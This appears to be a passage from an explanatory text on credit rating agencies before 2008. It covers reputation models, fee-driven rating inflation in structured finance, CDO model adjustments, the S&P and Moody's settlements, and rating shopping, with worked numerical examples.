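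Elamin builds two models in which an agency rates a new project in every period. In the first, nobody can verify a rating, and no equilibrium exists in which the agency always reveals what it knows, however much it values the future. In the second, investors have a fixed chance in each period of learning the project's true probability of default, and so whether the agency told the truth. A patient enough agency can then be honest in equilibrium, even if the chance of verification is small. But if the agency is too impatient, even certain verification will not keep it honest.

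Under the basic condition for honesty, both the adviser's patience (δ) and the chance of verification (*q*) matter. In the earlier example, an adviser with a δ of 0.9 turned down an extra $1 million if *q* was at least 0.22. If *q* is only 0.05, δ must be about 0.976 or higher for the adviser to refuse. With a δ of 0.6, future business is worth only $750,000, so the adviser takes the $1 million even if exposure is certain.

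In this model, investors can catch a false rating without waiting for a default, because an analyst who reads the company's accounts can challenge the rating while the bond is still paying. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency risked little by exaggerating the safety of a bond that would probably pay anyway. Elamin doubts Mathis and colleagues' assumption that a scandal in structured finance would destroy an agency's corporate business, because investors could still check its corporate ratings.

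A rating can be wrong by a little or a lot, but the model doesn't include this difference because it treats every rating as either truthful or false. Analysts can easily see that a company with collapsing profits does not deserve AAA. It is much harder to prove that a company rated BBB+ should be BBB, since reasonable people could disagree by a notch. Reputation should therefore prevent large exaggerations better than small ones, which would explain why studies of corporate bonds keep finding modest distortions instead of wildly wrong grades.

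### How much did the distortions matter?

The shifts in grades after S&P's new fees and Moody's listing were small compared with the rating scale, which has 21 steps in Kedia and colleagues' data. In S&P's records, companies rated BBB defaulted within three years less than a quarter as often as those rated BB. An average error of half a notch would leave most of that information intact. Corporate ratings were still useful to investors who wanted to separate strong companies from weak ones.

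Ratings were less reliable for investors who needed a precise price. Jiang and colleagues found an effect of ten basis points, which is $1,000 a year on a $1 million holding. Under Moody's benchmark for Baa1, the expected loss on the same holding can be up to about $1,210 a year. A distortion that looks minor on the rating scale can therefore be nearly as large as the expected loss on a fairly safe bond.

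Small errors also matter more at the border between investment grade and junk, where one notch can decide whether a fund or bank may buy a bond. Kedia and colleagues looked at the few bonds Moody's and S&P placed on opposite sides of that border. The median Moody's rating was one notch tougher than S&P's before 2000 and one notch more lenient afterwards.

Many rules require investors to use ratings, so it is hard to tell how much of a modern rating's effect on prices comes from its information. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) avoids this problem by studying John Moody's first railway ratings, from 1909, before any such rules existed. When Moody rated a bond lower than its market price implied, the bond's yield rose, even though public information explained most of his ratings. Investors evidently found the ratings useful, but Moody was selling his manual to them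 and not charging the railways.

Some modern investors allow for the agencies' incentives. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than their observable characteristics would predict, but did not default less often. Investors paid less for these companies' bonds, and the bonds' prices followed the ratings less closely. In the loans Herpfer and Maturana studied, the lending banks charged a margin over the benchmark interest rate that was about 6 per cent higher where the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. The banks were also more likely to sell such loans, and sold them faster. The mutual funds and other investors who later traded the loans demanded much less compensation for the same conflict of interest.

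## Were ratings before 2008 less reliable where the fees were larger?

The distortions that economists found in corporate bond ratings were mostly fractions of a notch. Structured finance is a harder test of reputation because, by the mid-2000s, it earned the agencies more than corporate bonds did, and a few banks and lenders supplied much of the business. If fees bias ratings, the errors should be worst there. Economists have tested this by comparing different kinds of debt with the same grade, and by comparing large and small clients within the mortgage market.

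### The same grade on different kinds of debt

The agencies said that a grade means the same thing on any kind of debt. S&P's president told the House of Representatives in 2011 that "we have always had one scale", and a managing director of Moody's described ratings to the SEC as a "common language of credit". In *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes* (2017), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund tested this claim on Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. The table gives some of their results, as summarized by the Review of Finance, which published the paper.

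| Kind of debt | A-rated debt that defaulted | Accuracy ratio, all grades | Downgrades minus upgrades, A-rated debt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | 0.51% | 0.40 | 12.39 |
| Financial (banks, insurers) | 4.13% | 0.30 | −2.25 |
| Structured | 26.97% | 0.16 | 36.39 |
| Municipal | 0.00% | 0.44 | −48.11 |
| Sovereign | 0.00% | 0.36 | −17.71 |

An A-rated structured security was about 53 times as likely to default as an A-rated corporate bond. The default rates cover five years, according to *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, a Money and Banking blog post on the same research. The municipal figures come from a sample, while the data for most other kinds of debt are complete.

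The accuracy ratio measures how well the grades sort debt by risk. It is based on a graph of the share of all defaults found as we count through the bonds from the lowest grade to the highest. If the grades were random, the first fifth of the bonds would contain about a fifth of the defaults, and the graph would be a straight diagonal. If the grades are informative, most defaults come early and the graph rises above the diagonal. The ratio is the area between the graph and the diagonal, which is 0 for random grades and, when defaults are rare, almost 0.5 for perfect ones. For example, if there were only two grades and the lower one covered a fifth of the bonds, the ratio would be 0.40, the corporate figure, if that fifth contained every default, and 0.16, the structured finance figure, if it contained only 52 per cent of them.

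An agency that rated every bond three notches too high would still rank them correctly, so a good accuracy ratio does not show that the grades are right. Later rating changes better indicate the direction of the errors. Moody's downgraded far more A-rated structured securities than it upgraded, so its grades for them had been too generous. It did the reverse with municipal bonds, which it had graded too harshly.

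### Where the money came from

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund argue that the errors were larger where the agencies earned more revenue. According to Money and Banking, structured finance was Moody's largest source of income from 2000 to 2008, and public finance, which includes municipal bonds, was consistently the smallest. In 2005 structured finance ratings brought in 2.5 times as much as corporate bond ratings, but by 2009 corporate bonds were ahead again.

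He, Qian and Strahan (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, give a much smaller gap. They put structured products at 44 per cent of Moody's revenue in 2006 and corporate bonds at 32 per cent, a ratio of only 1.4. The gap seems smaller because they define corporate revenue more broadly. Moody's *Annual Report 2006* divides revenue of $2,037 million into structured finance (44 per cent), corporate finance (19), financial institutions and sovereigns (13), research (13), risk software (7) and public finance (4). The 32 per cent figure evidently combines corporate finance with financial institutions and sovereigns. With corporate finance alone, the ratio is 2.3. Structured and corporate revenue grew at almost the same rate in 2006, so the ratio for 2005 should also have been about 2.3, not far from 2.5.

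In the same breakdown, revenue predicts the two extremes, structured and municipal debt, but not the order of the kinds in between. Moody's earned less from financial institutions and sovereigns together than from ordinary companies, yet A-rated financial debt defaulted eight times as often as A-rated corporate debt. Sovereign debt, which Moody's counts in the same line of business as financial debt, did not default at all.

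### Opacity, regulation and bad timing

Structured securities were hard to assess, and that alone could have inflated their grades. When agencies disagree more, an issuer that publishes only the best opinion gets a higher grade, even if every agency is honest. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund reply that municipal and sovereign debt is also opaque, because accounting standards vary, yet Moody's inflated those ratings least. This reply is only partly convincing. A city with obscure accounts can still be very unlikely to default, since it can raise taxes, but a CDO's risk of default depended on the things that were hard to assess, which were the quality of its loans and the chance of their failing together.

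Regulated investors might also have pressed the agencies for high grades. An insurer, for example, might want a BB bond rated BBB so that it could hold the bond. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund argue that such pressure would have inflated the grades of all kinds of debt at all times, whereas only some kinds were inflated, and only in some periods. But the pressure could have differed between kinds of debt. CDO tranches paid more interest than similarly rated corporate bonds, so a bank that had to hold the same capital against both had more to gain from a generous grade on the CDO.

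Issuers sold so many structured securities just before the crash that even honest ratings from 2006 could look terrible by 2010. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund therefore accounted for when each bond was issued, along with its size, interest rate and maturity, and the differences in later rating changes remained. They were largest from 2007 to 2010 but also existed in other periods. A few bad years for debt in general therefore can't explain the pattern, though the housing crash might explain much of it, since mortgage securities depended so heavily on house prices.

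In the earlier CDO example, a one-point error in the estimated default rate was enough to make a tranche fail nearly 25 per cent of the time, which is close to the default rate of A-rated structured debt in the table. An honest mistake could therefore have produced a default rate this high. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund conclude that differences in agencies' incentives and in the underlying risks together best explain their results.

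### Large issuers and small ones

Comparing clients within the mortgage market avoids much of this difficulty, because a fall in house prices hurts large and small issuers alike. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2011), He, Qian and Strahan studied mortgage-backed securities that private firms issued from 2000 to 2006. The ten largest issuers accounted for 55 to 68 per cent of new securities each year, and any of them could take a lot of business away from an agency. The top five in 2006 were Countrywide, General Motors (through its finance arm), Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and IndyMac. He, Qian and Strahan point out that all five failed in the crisis.

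Large issuers got AAA grades on a larger share of each deal than small issuers did. In the median deal, the gap grew from almost nothing in 2000 to about 10 percentage points in 2006. But after allowing for the visible features of the loans, He and colleagues found that an issuer with a tenth of the market got only about 1.5 to 2 points more than a very small one. The effect disappeared when they compared each issuer only with itself over time.

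This test probably understates any favouritism towards large issuers, because researchers can't see everything about the loans. Suppose a small issuer's pool deserves to be 90 per cent AAA, while a large issuer's pool of weaker loans deserves 80 per cent. If the agency gives both 90 per cent, researchers who can't see that the loans differ will think it treated the issuers equally, although the large issuer got 10 points too many. An issuer that expects lenient treatment also has good reason to put weaker loans into its deals. Large issuers' deals were indeed riskier on the features that He and colleagues could observe, with more loans from Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where house prices rose and then fell most.

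He and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at the spread that investors demanded when they first bought the securities, which researchers can observe without data on the underlying loans. If the grade captured all the risk, buyers would ask the same spread for two similar AAA tranches, whoever issued them. A higher spread on the large issuer's tranche means buyers knew of, or suspected, some risk that the grade left out.

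Jie He and colleagues found that in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, large issuers' tranches paid about 10 per cent more spread than small issuers' tranches with the same grade, or some 15 basis points on an average spread of 147. They found no significant gap in other years. In the boom, the gap was similar for AAA and lower-rated tranches, and it remained when they compared each issuer with itself over time.

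Prices later moved as the yields had implied. By April 2009, large issuers' tranches from the boom had lost about 10 percentage points more of their value than similar tranches from small issuers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from yields. The study by He and colleagues had price histories for only 9,299 tranches, compared with yields for more than 65,000, and the result for AAA tranches did not hold up when they compared each issuer with itself.

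Buyers were also wary of tranches with fewer ratings. Below AAA, a tranche with one rating paid a spread roughly 7 to 9 per cent higher than a tranche rated by all three agencies, and a tranche with two ratings paid 4 to 5 per cent more. Buyers could reasonably suspect that the issuer had seen the missing grade and rejected it. Where the published grades disagreed, the spread was about 10 per cent higher, so an issuer could save money by keeping the lower grade unpublished. During the boom, agencies' published grades differed on 14 per cent of large issuers' tranches and 21 per cent of small issuers', which He and colleagues take as a sign that large issuers shopped more for ratings.

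None of this proves that the agencies knowingly favoured large issuers. Large issuers may have been better at choosing weak loans that looked good in the agencies' models. Investors who already held a lot of Countrywide's securities may also have wanted extra interest to buy more. But the agencies had access to unpublished information about these deals, so they should have been able to detect a weakness that buyers could.

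### A name for leniency

A large issuer can reward a lenient agency because it will soon need another deal rated. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) models this with an agency that wants both of the reputations described earlier, a public one for credibility and a private one for leniency. Where there are few issuers, as in the market for mortgage securities, the agency may inflate ratings to have both.

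The basic condition for honesty shows why the number of clients matters. Let the agency's future business again be worth $4.5 million, and suppose a client will leave for good unless the agency inflates one rating. If the client brings a share *s* of the business, a refusal costs the agency *s* × $4.5 million. Inflating the rating costs it the whole $4.5 million with probability *q*. Leaving aside the fee for the deal itself, the agency gives in when

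*s* > *q*.

The agency grants a one-off favour to a client with a tenth of its business if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent, but to a client with a thousandth only if the chance is below 0.1 per cent. A large client that demanded a favour every year would have less power, because the agency would run the risk each time. With a δ of 0.9, the agency would grant yearly favours to a client with a tenth of its business only if the yearly chance of discovery was below about 1.1 per cent.

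In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) directly measured how much business each issuer brought each agency. For each deal, they added up all the structured securities from the same issuer that the agency rated within six months before or after it. Issuers split their business between agencies in different proportions. Between 1999 and 2011, Bank of America brought S&P 76 per cent more business than it brought Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland brought them equal amounts. Efing and Hau could therefore compare the ratings that different agencies gave the same issuer's securities, so an issuer's general skill or reputation can't explain their results.

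Efing and Hau scored each deal by replacing each tranche's grade with the extra yield that investors typically demanded for that grade over AAA, then averaging these yields, weighted by tranche size. A lower score means better grades. The extra yield for BBB was 78 basis points, so a deal that was 90 per cent AAA and 10 per cent BBB would score 7.8. They calculated that when an issuer gave an agency about four times as much business, its deal's score fell by 41 per cent, or about 4 basis points from an average of 10. If investors took the grades at face value, that would save the issuer $400,000 a year on a $1 billion deal.

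All three agencies gave better ratings to the issuers that brought them more business. The effect was stronger in deals with many tranches and in 2004 to 2006. Better loans do not explain the effect. At Moody's, an average of 33 per cent of a deal was rated below AAA, but only 26 per cent was for the top tenth of its clients, even though the borrowers in those clients' deals were late with payments more often. Most of the deals in Efing and Hau's main sample were European, so the pattern was not limited to American mortgage lenders.

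Good ratings could also lead to more business, rather than the other way around. If an agency's honest method happens to favor a bank's loans, the bank will bring it more deals. Efing and Hau's comparison can't rule this out. There is some evidence, though, that commercial staff had a say in how S&P rated. S&P describes its fee negotiators as separate from its analysts. But a 2013 US Justice Department lawsuit, which Efing and Hau quote, cited an S&P memorandum of July 2004 that gave "Client Value Managers" a role in discussing rating criteria.

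### Buyers who saw the risk and still bought

From 2004 to 2006, buyers evidently doubted some of the ratings, but they asked for slightly more interest and bought the securities anyway. The issuer paid that interest, and the agency still collected its fee. The agency would have suffered only if buyers had demanded so much interest that issuers no longer found its ratings worth paying for.

Buyers also demanded little extra interest on large issuers' tranches compared with what they later lost. The average tranche had an expected life of 5.6 years, so an extra 15 basis points a year added up to 0.84 per cent of the investment. Large issuers' tranches later fell by about 10 percentage points more than small issuers'. Ignoring any reward for bearing risk, the extra interest was fair only if buyers put the chance of such a fall at about one in twelve. That estimate was not absurd in 2005, and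 panic probably pushed prices in April 2009 below what the securities were worth. But buyers seem to have noticed which issuers were riskier without foreseeing how large the losses could be. In the analysis by He and colleagues, the initial yield accounted for very little of the large issuers' worse performance.

Some buyers had reason to welcome a generous grade. Under the US capital rule of 2001, a bank needed only a fifth as much capital to hold a AAA tranche as to hold a BBB one. If a bank suspected that a AAA tranche deserved a BBB, and the tranche paid some extra interest to compensate, the bank could earn that interest while holding less capital, and would gain nothing by punishing the agency. Issuers kept buying ratings that investors did not fully believe. This counts against Cole and Cooley's claim that issuers have no reason to buy such ratings, but fits their view that regulation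 was the more likely source of trouble.

The yields also don't show that every buyer had doubts, because a market price reflects the views of many investors, who all receive the same interest. A pension fund that trusted the AAA grade got the same extra 15 basis points as a hedge fund that had studied the loans, and the pension fund may have thought it had found a bargain.

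## Did the agencies bend their own models, or make honest mistakes?

An agency that inflates ratings to please its clients and one that honestly misjudges a new kind of security can end up with the same record of defaults. The agencies have said they made mistakes. Deven Sharma, then president of S&P, told the House of Representatives in October 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated the housing collapse and that there was no evidence of misconduct by S&P's analysts. Researchers and investigators have since looked beyond default rates and studied the agencies' models, the work of their monitoring staff and their internal documents.

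### The case for honest error

The agencies had little evidence of what a housing slump would do to these securities. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, note that new lending to subprime borrowers, who have weak or short credit histories, grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. There was therefore little data on how often such borrowers default.

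On a call in March 2007, Fitch's staff told First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, that their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said that if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year for a long period, the model would break down completely and losses might reach the AA or AAA tranches. The call suggests overconfidence more than deceit, because people who knew they were selling false ratings would have been unlikely to volunteer this to an investor.

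Regulators were overconfident too. In 2005 a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements concluded that conflicts of interest were unlikely to be much worse in structured finance than in ordinary bonds, partly because agencies had reputations to protect.

Even a careful agency could have gone badly wrong about correlation, the tendency of loans to default together. The earlier CDO, built from tranche 10 of 100 mortgage pools, owed its 88 Aaa tranches to the assumption that mortgages default independently. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a national housing slump. Each mortgage has a 14 per cent chance of default in a slump and a 4 per cent chance otherwise, so the average is still 5 per cent. The chance that two particular mortgages both default rises from 0.25 per cent to

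0.1 × 0.14² + 0.9 × 0.04² = 0.34 per cent.

Coval and colleagues measure correlation as the increase in this joint probability divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each loan's chance of default. Here that is 0.0009/0.0475, or about 0.02, on a scale where 0 means defaults are independent and 1 means the loans always default together.

| Tranche | Chance of failing if defaults are independent | Chance of failing with a correlation of 0.02 |
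|---|---|---|
| Mortgage pool, tranche 10 | 2.82% | 9.7% |
| Mortgage pool, tranche 30 | Almost zero | 0.0003% |
| CDO, tranche 80 | Almost zero | 10% |

In a slump, about 91 of the 100 tranches in the CDO fail together, which wipes out even tranche 80. The senior tranches of the mortgage pools are still safe enough for an Aaa rating. An analyst with data from only a few good years could easily miss a correlation of 0.02, and would then give an Aaa rating to a security with a one-in-ten chance of failing.

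Coval and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in a more realistic simulation of a CDO built from the middle tranches of 40 bond pools. When they raised the correlation within each pool from 0.2 to 0.4, the rating of the CDO's own middle tranche fell from AAA to the B range. At 0.6 it fell to C. The most senior tranche stayed at AAA, but the simulation treated defaults in different pools as independent, and a national slump would hit all the pools at once.

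### What the model allowed and what the agency granted

An honest agency with a bad model would still follow it. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) tested whether one of the three large agencies followed its model, using the agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007.

The agency's model simulated losses on a CDO's assets and found the level that losses should exceed no more often than a AAA bond defaults. If that level was 30 per cent of the pool, the junior tranches had to absorb the first 30 per cent of losses, and the agency could rate the other 70 per cent of the deal AAA. Griffin and Tang subtracted the AAA share that the model allowed from the share that the agency actually rated AAA, and called the difference an adjustment.

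In Griffin and Tang's 2009 working paper, AAA tranches made up 75.5 per cent of a deal on average, while the model allowed 63.4 per cent. The paper's abstract calls the tranches "12.1% larger", but 12.1 is the difference in percentage points, and the tranches were about 19 per cent larger than the model allowed. The abstract of the published version omits the average but reports the same pattern.

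The agency adjusted 84 per cent of the deals upwards, with the largest adjustments going to the deals that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the average AAA share was 42.6 per cent under the model, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. It added almost nothing in the top fifth. As a result, very different pools ended up with similar AAA shares, which would suit a banker selling a standard product.

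An adjustment isn't misconduct in itself. The agencies had always said committees decided ratings and models were only one input. Insurance, a line of credit or an experienced manager could make a deal safer than the model implied. But Griffin and Tang found that these features explained almost none of the differences in adjustments. The agency also required a separate test of whether a deal's cash flows could withstand heavy losses. If that test had justified the adjustments, deals that passed it by a wide margin should have received larger ones, but they received smaller ones.

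Later downgrades are better evidence. Deals with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades up to July 2009, even after Griffin and Tang allowed for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If the adjustments had reflected good judgement about the deals' hidden strengths, the adjusted deals would have been at least as safe as the others.

They also found that the agency did not apply its published standard for AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA. From about that month, most new deals met the AAA standard exactly, while the agency kept monitoring older deals by the looser one. Griffin and Tang could find no announcement of a change. The looser standard added only 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share, much less than the adjustments did, but it is harder to explain as a judgement about particular deals. Together, the adjustments and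 the looser standard left the average AAA tranche with only enough protection for a BBB rating.

### The agency's own monitors

Agencies also employ surveillance staff, who monitor securities after the first rating and do not have to win the banks' business. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the surveillance staff's assumptions with those of colleagues at the same agency who had assigned the ratings using the same model. It covers 355 CDOs whose first monitoring report appeared within 180 days of the rating.

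The monitors' estimates of correlation were 14.9 per cent higher on average. They judged the CDO's assets to be at least one notch worse in 36.8 per cent of deals, and at least one notch better in only 9.9 per cent. Griffin and Tang considered several innocent explanations. The gap also appeared in deals with complete or nearly complete pools, so it cannot be due only to managers buying more assets after the first rating. It existed before 2007, so the crash did not cause it. The monitors' higher correlation estimates also helped predict which AAA tranches the agency would later downgrade.

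To qualify for AAA, a tranche had to be able to survive losses larger than those in the model's AAA scenario. Under the monitors' assumptions, 19.7 per cent of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed this test. The agency had not downgraded any of those tranches by the date of the first monitoring report.

This is good evidence that people who deal with clients make more generous assumptions, but the difference was modest. In the monitors' AAA scenario, the average pool lost about 34 per cent, against 32.5 per cent in the original ratings. About four-fifths of the deals would have kept all their AAA grades under the monitors' assumptions. Yet in the larger sample of 916 CDOs, only 36.9 per cent of the original AAA ratings remained by July 2009. The monitors' model probably missed much the same risks as everyone else's.

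### What the e-mails and staffing records show

The best-known messages of the period come from an April 2007 exchange between two S&P analysts. One worried that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The SEC found this exchange among more than two million e-mails, and a few cynical jokes in so large a collection prove little about how an agency sets ratings.

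Messages about particular decisions are more informative. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published an August 2004 S&P e-mail announcing a meeting to discuss "adjusting criteria" for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that a rival's looser assumptions could add to this pressure.

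After examining Moody's and S&P for two years, the Subcommittee concluded in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that the agencies had used inaccurate models and put too few resources into rating new securities and monitoring old ones. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

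Thin staffing falls between the two explanations. An overworked analyst who misses a problem has made an honest mistake, but managers chose to save money by not hiring a second analyst, which made such mistakes more likely. Outsiders see only the finished rating, so an agency can cut back on analysis for years without any visible loss of quality.

### What the agencies acknowledged

S&P settled with the US Justice Department and a group of states in 2015 for about $1.38 billion. PBS reported that it did not have to admit wrongdoing, but it agreed to a statement of facts, the department's *Annex 1*, which describes two periods.

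In 2004, while S&P was updating its CDO model, the head of its global CDO group resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he believed they would hurt S&P's market share and ratings business. In July 2005 S&P showed a new version to investment banks, and one replied that S&P would lose its advantage in some lower-rated deals. The manager in charge of the CDO group then reported that the release had been "toned down and slowed down".

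The second period began in late 2006, when S&P's monitoring group saw that many of that year's subprime loans were already seriously overdue. On February 7, 2007, the group recommended a public warning on the weaker tranches of about 30 mortgage deals. A committee that included staff who rated new deals cut the list to 18 tranches from 11 deals. The group's head wrote that she was "fine" with the result, but several colleagues recalled that she regularly complained that executives stopped her from downgrading because they feared for the ratings business.

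S&P kept rating CDOs that contained these securities, and did not adjust its criteria for the downgrades its analysts expected. In the first week of July 2007, S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage securities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. On July 10, S&P warned that it might downgrade 612 existing ones. Ignorance of the housing market can't explain what S&P did in these months, because its own staff had described the problem in writing.

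Moody's reached a similar *Settlement Agreement* with the Department of Justice and a group of states in 2017, for $863.8 million. It acknowledged that from April 2004 it had rated many CDO tranches Aaa using a looser limit on expected loss than the one it published. The looser limit was the geometric mean of the published limits for Aaa and Aa1, the next grade down. If Aa1 allowed ten times the loss of Aaa, for example, the looser limit would be about 3.2 times the published Aaa limit, or an expected loss of $51 instead of $16 on a $1 million bond.

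The committee that approved this had an analytical reason. According to minutes quoted in the statement of facts, its members thought the Aaa limit far too strict given the history of corporate defaults. They also recorded that the limit had become "a serious business issue" for one type of CDO, and that Moody's would make no formal announcement. Many of the banks that arranged CDOs knew of the change, but Moody's never told the wider market. A sincere belief that the limit was too strict would not have been a reason to keep the change from investors. Moody's later described the effect as about half a notch, too little to turn a sound tranche into a bad one.

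Moody's also knew of an error in its ratings of mortgage securities. To set ratings below Aaa, it used a shortcut that assumed the protection needed for a B2 rating equaled the pool's expected loss. An internal memo from January 2007 said that this was "NOT correct", called the subject "pretty sensitive" and advised staff to avoid wording that would reveal it. That October, a senior manager wrote that a first check had found the ratings off by four notches.

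Sales staff were still putting pressure on analysts years later. In 2022 the SEC found that S&P's commercial employees had e-mailed analysts to warn that losing a mortgage deal could "present general reputational risk". They evidently meant risk to S&P's reputation with issuers.

### How much each explanation accounts for

Honest error probably accounts for most of the collapse in mortgage CDOs. In Griffin and Tang's sample, the average adjustment was 8.1 points for CDOs built mostly from mortgage securities and 16.0 points for CDOs built from loans, chiefly to companies. By July 2009 the agencies had downgraded 78.6 per cent of the AAA tranches in the mortgage group and 30 per cent in the loan group. If adjustments had been the main cause, the loan CDOs should have done worse. But the agencies may still have been lenient when they rated the underlying mortgage securities. The CDO model used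 those ratings as inputs, so any leniency in them would not appear as an adjustment.

Deliberate leniency explains a smaller part of the losses but much of the agencies' conduct. The agencies made AAA tranches larger than the model allowed and kept their looser standards from the public. Leniency also influenced which mistakes they corrected. A manager who delays a better model because the firm would lose deals is choosing to keep an error, even if the analyst who underestimated correlation made it honestly.

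Investors before 2008 could see none of this, and the collapse itself told them little about which agencies had been dishonest. Suppose they think an agency is 80 per cent likely to be honest. In a slump, its AAA tranches would collapse with a probability of 60 per cent if it were honest and 90 per cent if it were not. After a collapse, the probability that it is honest is

(0.8 × 0.6)/(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.73.

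A disastrous failure has lowered its reputation only from 80 to 73 per cent. In Lo's model, a single failure would have reduced it to zero.

The evidence that distinguished error from leniency came from the agencies' own databases and from documents that investigators obtained, and much of it arrived late. S&P acknowledged in 2015 what it had done in 2005, and the prospect of losing business ten years later is a weak deterrent. Griffin and Tang also did not name the agency in their main study, so an investor who accepted all their findings still would not have known which of the three agencies to avoid.

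## What happens when issuers can choose among agencies?

Investors before 2008 could not tell which agencies were lenient, but a bank that had a new deal rated every few weeks soon learned which agency's model favored its deals. In rating shopping, an issuer sounds out several agencies and publishes only the best ratings, which can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. In rating catering, an agency that fears losing the business loosens its standard to match a rival.

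### The best of several honest opinions

Suppose two honest agencies rate the same bond. Each makes an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors are normally distributed and independent. The issuer publishes only the higher rating, which equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias, but the gap has an expected size of 2σ/√π, so on average the published rating is too high by

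σ/√π = 0.56σ.

If honest agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of three ratings is too high by 0.85σ on average, and the highest of five by 1.16σ. If σ is one notch, an issuer that can choose among three honest agencies gains most of a notch.

Agencies that use similar data and methods make similar errors, so an issuer gains less by choosing between them. If the correlation between two agencies' errors is *r*, the bias falls to σ√((1 − *r*)/π), which is 0.28σ when *r* is 0.75. Investors can also reduce the bias by insisting on two ratings. When an issuer publishes the best two of three, their average is 0.42σ too high, but the lower of the two has no bias because it is the middle of the three.

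Shopping also makes it harder for investors to learn which agencies deserve a good reputation, because they see only the published ratings. Suppose one of the two agencies is honest and the other inflates every rating by σ. The lenient agency gives the higher rating 76 per cent of the time, so it gets most of the business. On average, its published ratings are 1.29σ too high, and the honest agency's are 0.92σ too high because issuers use them only when they happen to be high. The difference of σ between the agencies' standards therefore shrinks to 0.37σ in their published ratings.

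### Why complexity makes shopping pay

Issuers have paid for ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that time agencies upgraded more securities than they downgraded. If shopping for the best rating inflates ratings, something must have made it more attractive in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp argue in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that securities had become more complex. Honest agencies give a simple bond nearly the same rating, so an issuer gains little from asking a second one. They disagree more about a complex security, so the issuer gains more from seeking several ratings and paying for the highest.

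Suppose a company borrows $100 million for seven years from investors who take ratings at face value. If each extra notch saves it 5 basis points a year, a notch is worth $350,000 over the life of the bond, ignoring discounting. When σ, the standard deviation of agencies' ratings of the same bond, is 0.2 of a notch, a second opinion raises the best rating by 0.11 of a notch on average, which is worth about $39,000. When σ is a full notch, a second opinion is worth about $197,000. If the second opinion costs $100,000, shopping for ratings saves the company money only when σ is more than about half a notch. An issuer that can design its own security therefore has a reason to make it harder to rate.

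According to Griffin and colleagues, a bank that received an unwelcome rating on a CDO could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating secret. They also found that the agencies often disagreed, which banks could exploit. For 716 CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P, the agencies' estimates of the assets' chance of default differed by an average of 30 per cent, and their estimates of correlation by 57 per cent.

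Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found that complexity also mattered for corporate bonds. The study estimated how generous each agency tended to be to each company. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favoured the company, especially if the bond was complex or had only one rating. Issuers also often waited until they had sold the bond to get a less favourable rating. Bonds with generous ratings were more likely to default, but investors had demanded higher yields on them from the start.

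### What a missing rating tells investors

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, investors make no allowance for ratings they can't see. Kronlund's yield data suggest that real investors make some allowance. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) models the case where investors are fully rational and both agencies are honest.

An issuer may shop for ratings by approaching several agencies and hiding the ratings it dislikes. Whether this works depends on whether investors know which agencies it approached. If they do, they will assume that any hidden rating is bad. An issuer with a decent rating will then publish it to avoid that suspicion, so only the worst ratings are left to hide. Hiding those achieves nothing because investors already assume they are bad, so shopping disappears even without a rule against it.

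But investors usually didn't know which agencies an issuer had approached. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, acknowledged in 2008 that there was a lot of ratings shopping. In remarks that Bolton and colleagues quote, he added that the market did not know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals". So a missing rating may mean that the agency disliked the deal or that the issuer never asked it for a rating.

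Suppose half of all projects are good, and each agency gives a high rating to 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones. An investor sees a project with one high rating. If the issuer asked only one agency, the project is 80 per cent likely to be good. If it asked both and hid a low rating, the two opinions cancel out and the probability is 50 per cent. Now suppose half of issuers ask one agency and half ask both, and those with two high ratings publish both. Two agencies disagree about 32 per cent of projects, whether good or bad, so the probability that the investor's project is good is

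(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.32)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.32) = 0.68.

A rational investor who assumes a 68 per cent chance that a project is good will pay the right price on average, but too little for projects that needed only one rating and too much for those with a hidden low rating. If a project is worth financing only when it is at least 60 per cent likely to be good, investors will finance some that they would have turned down had they seen both ratings.

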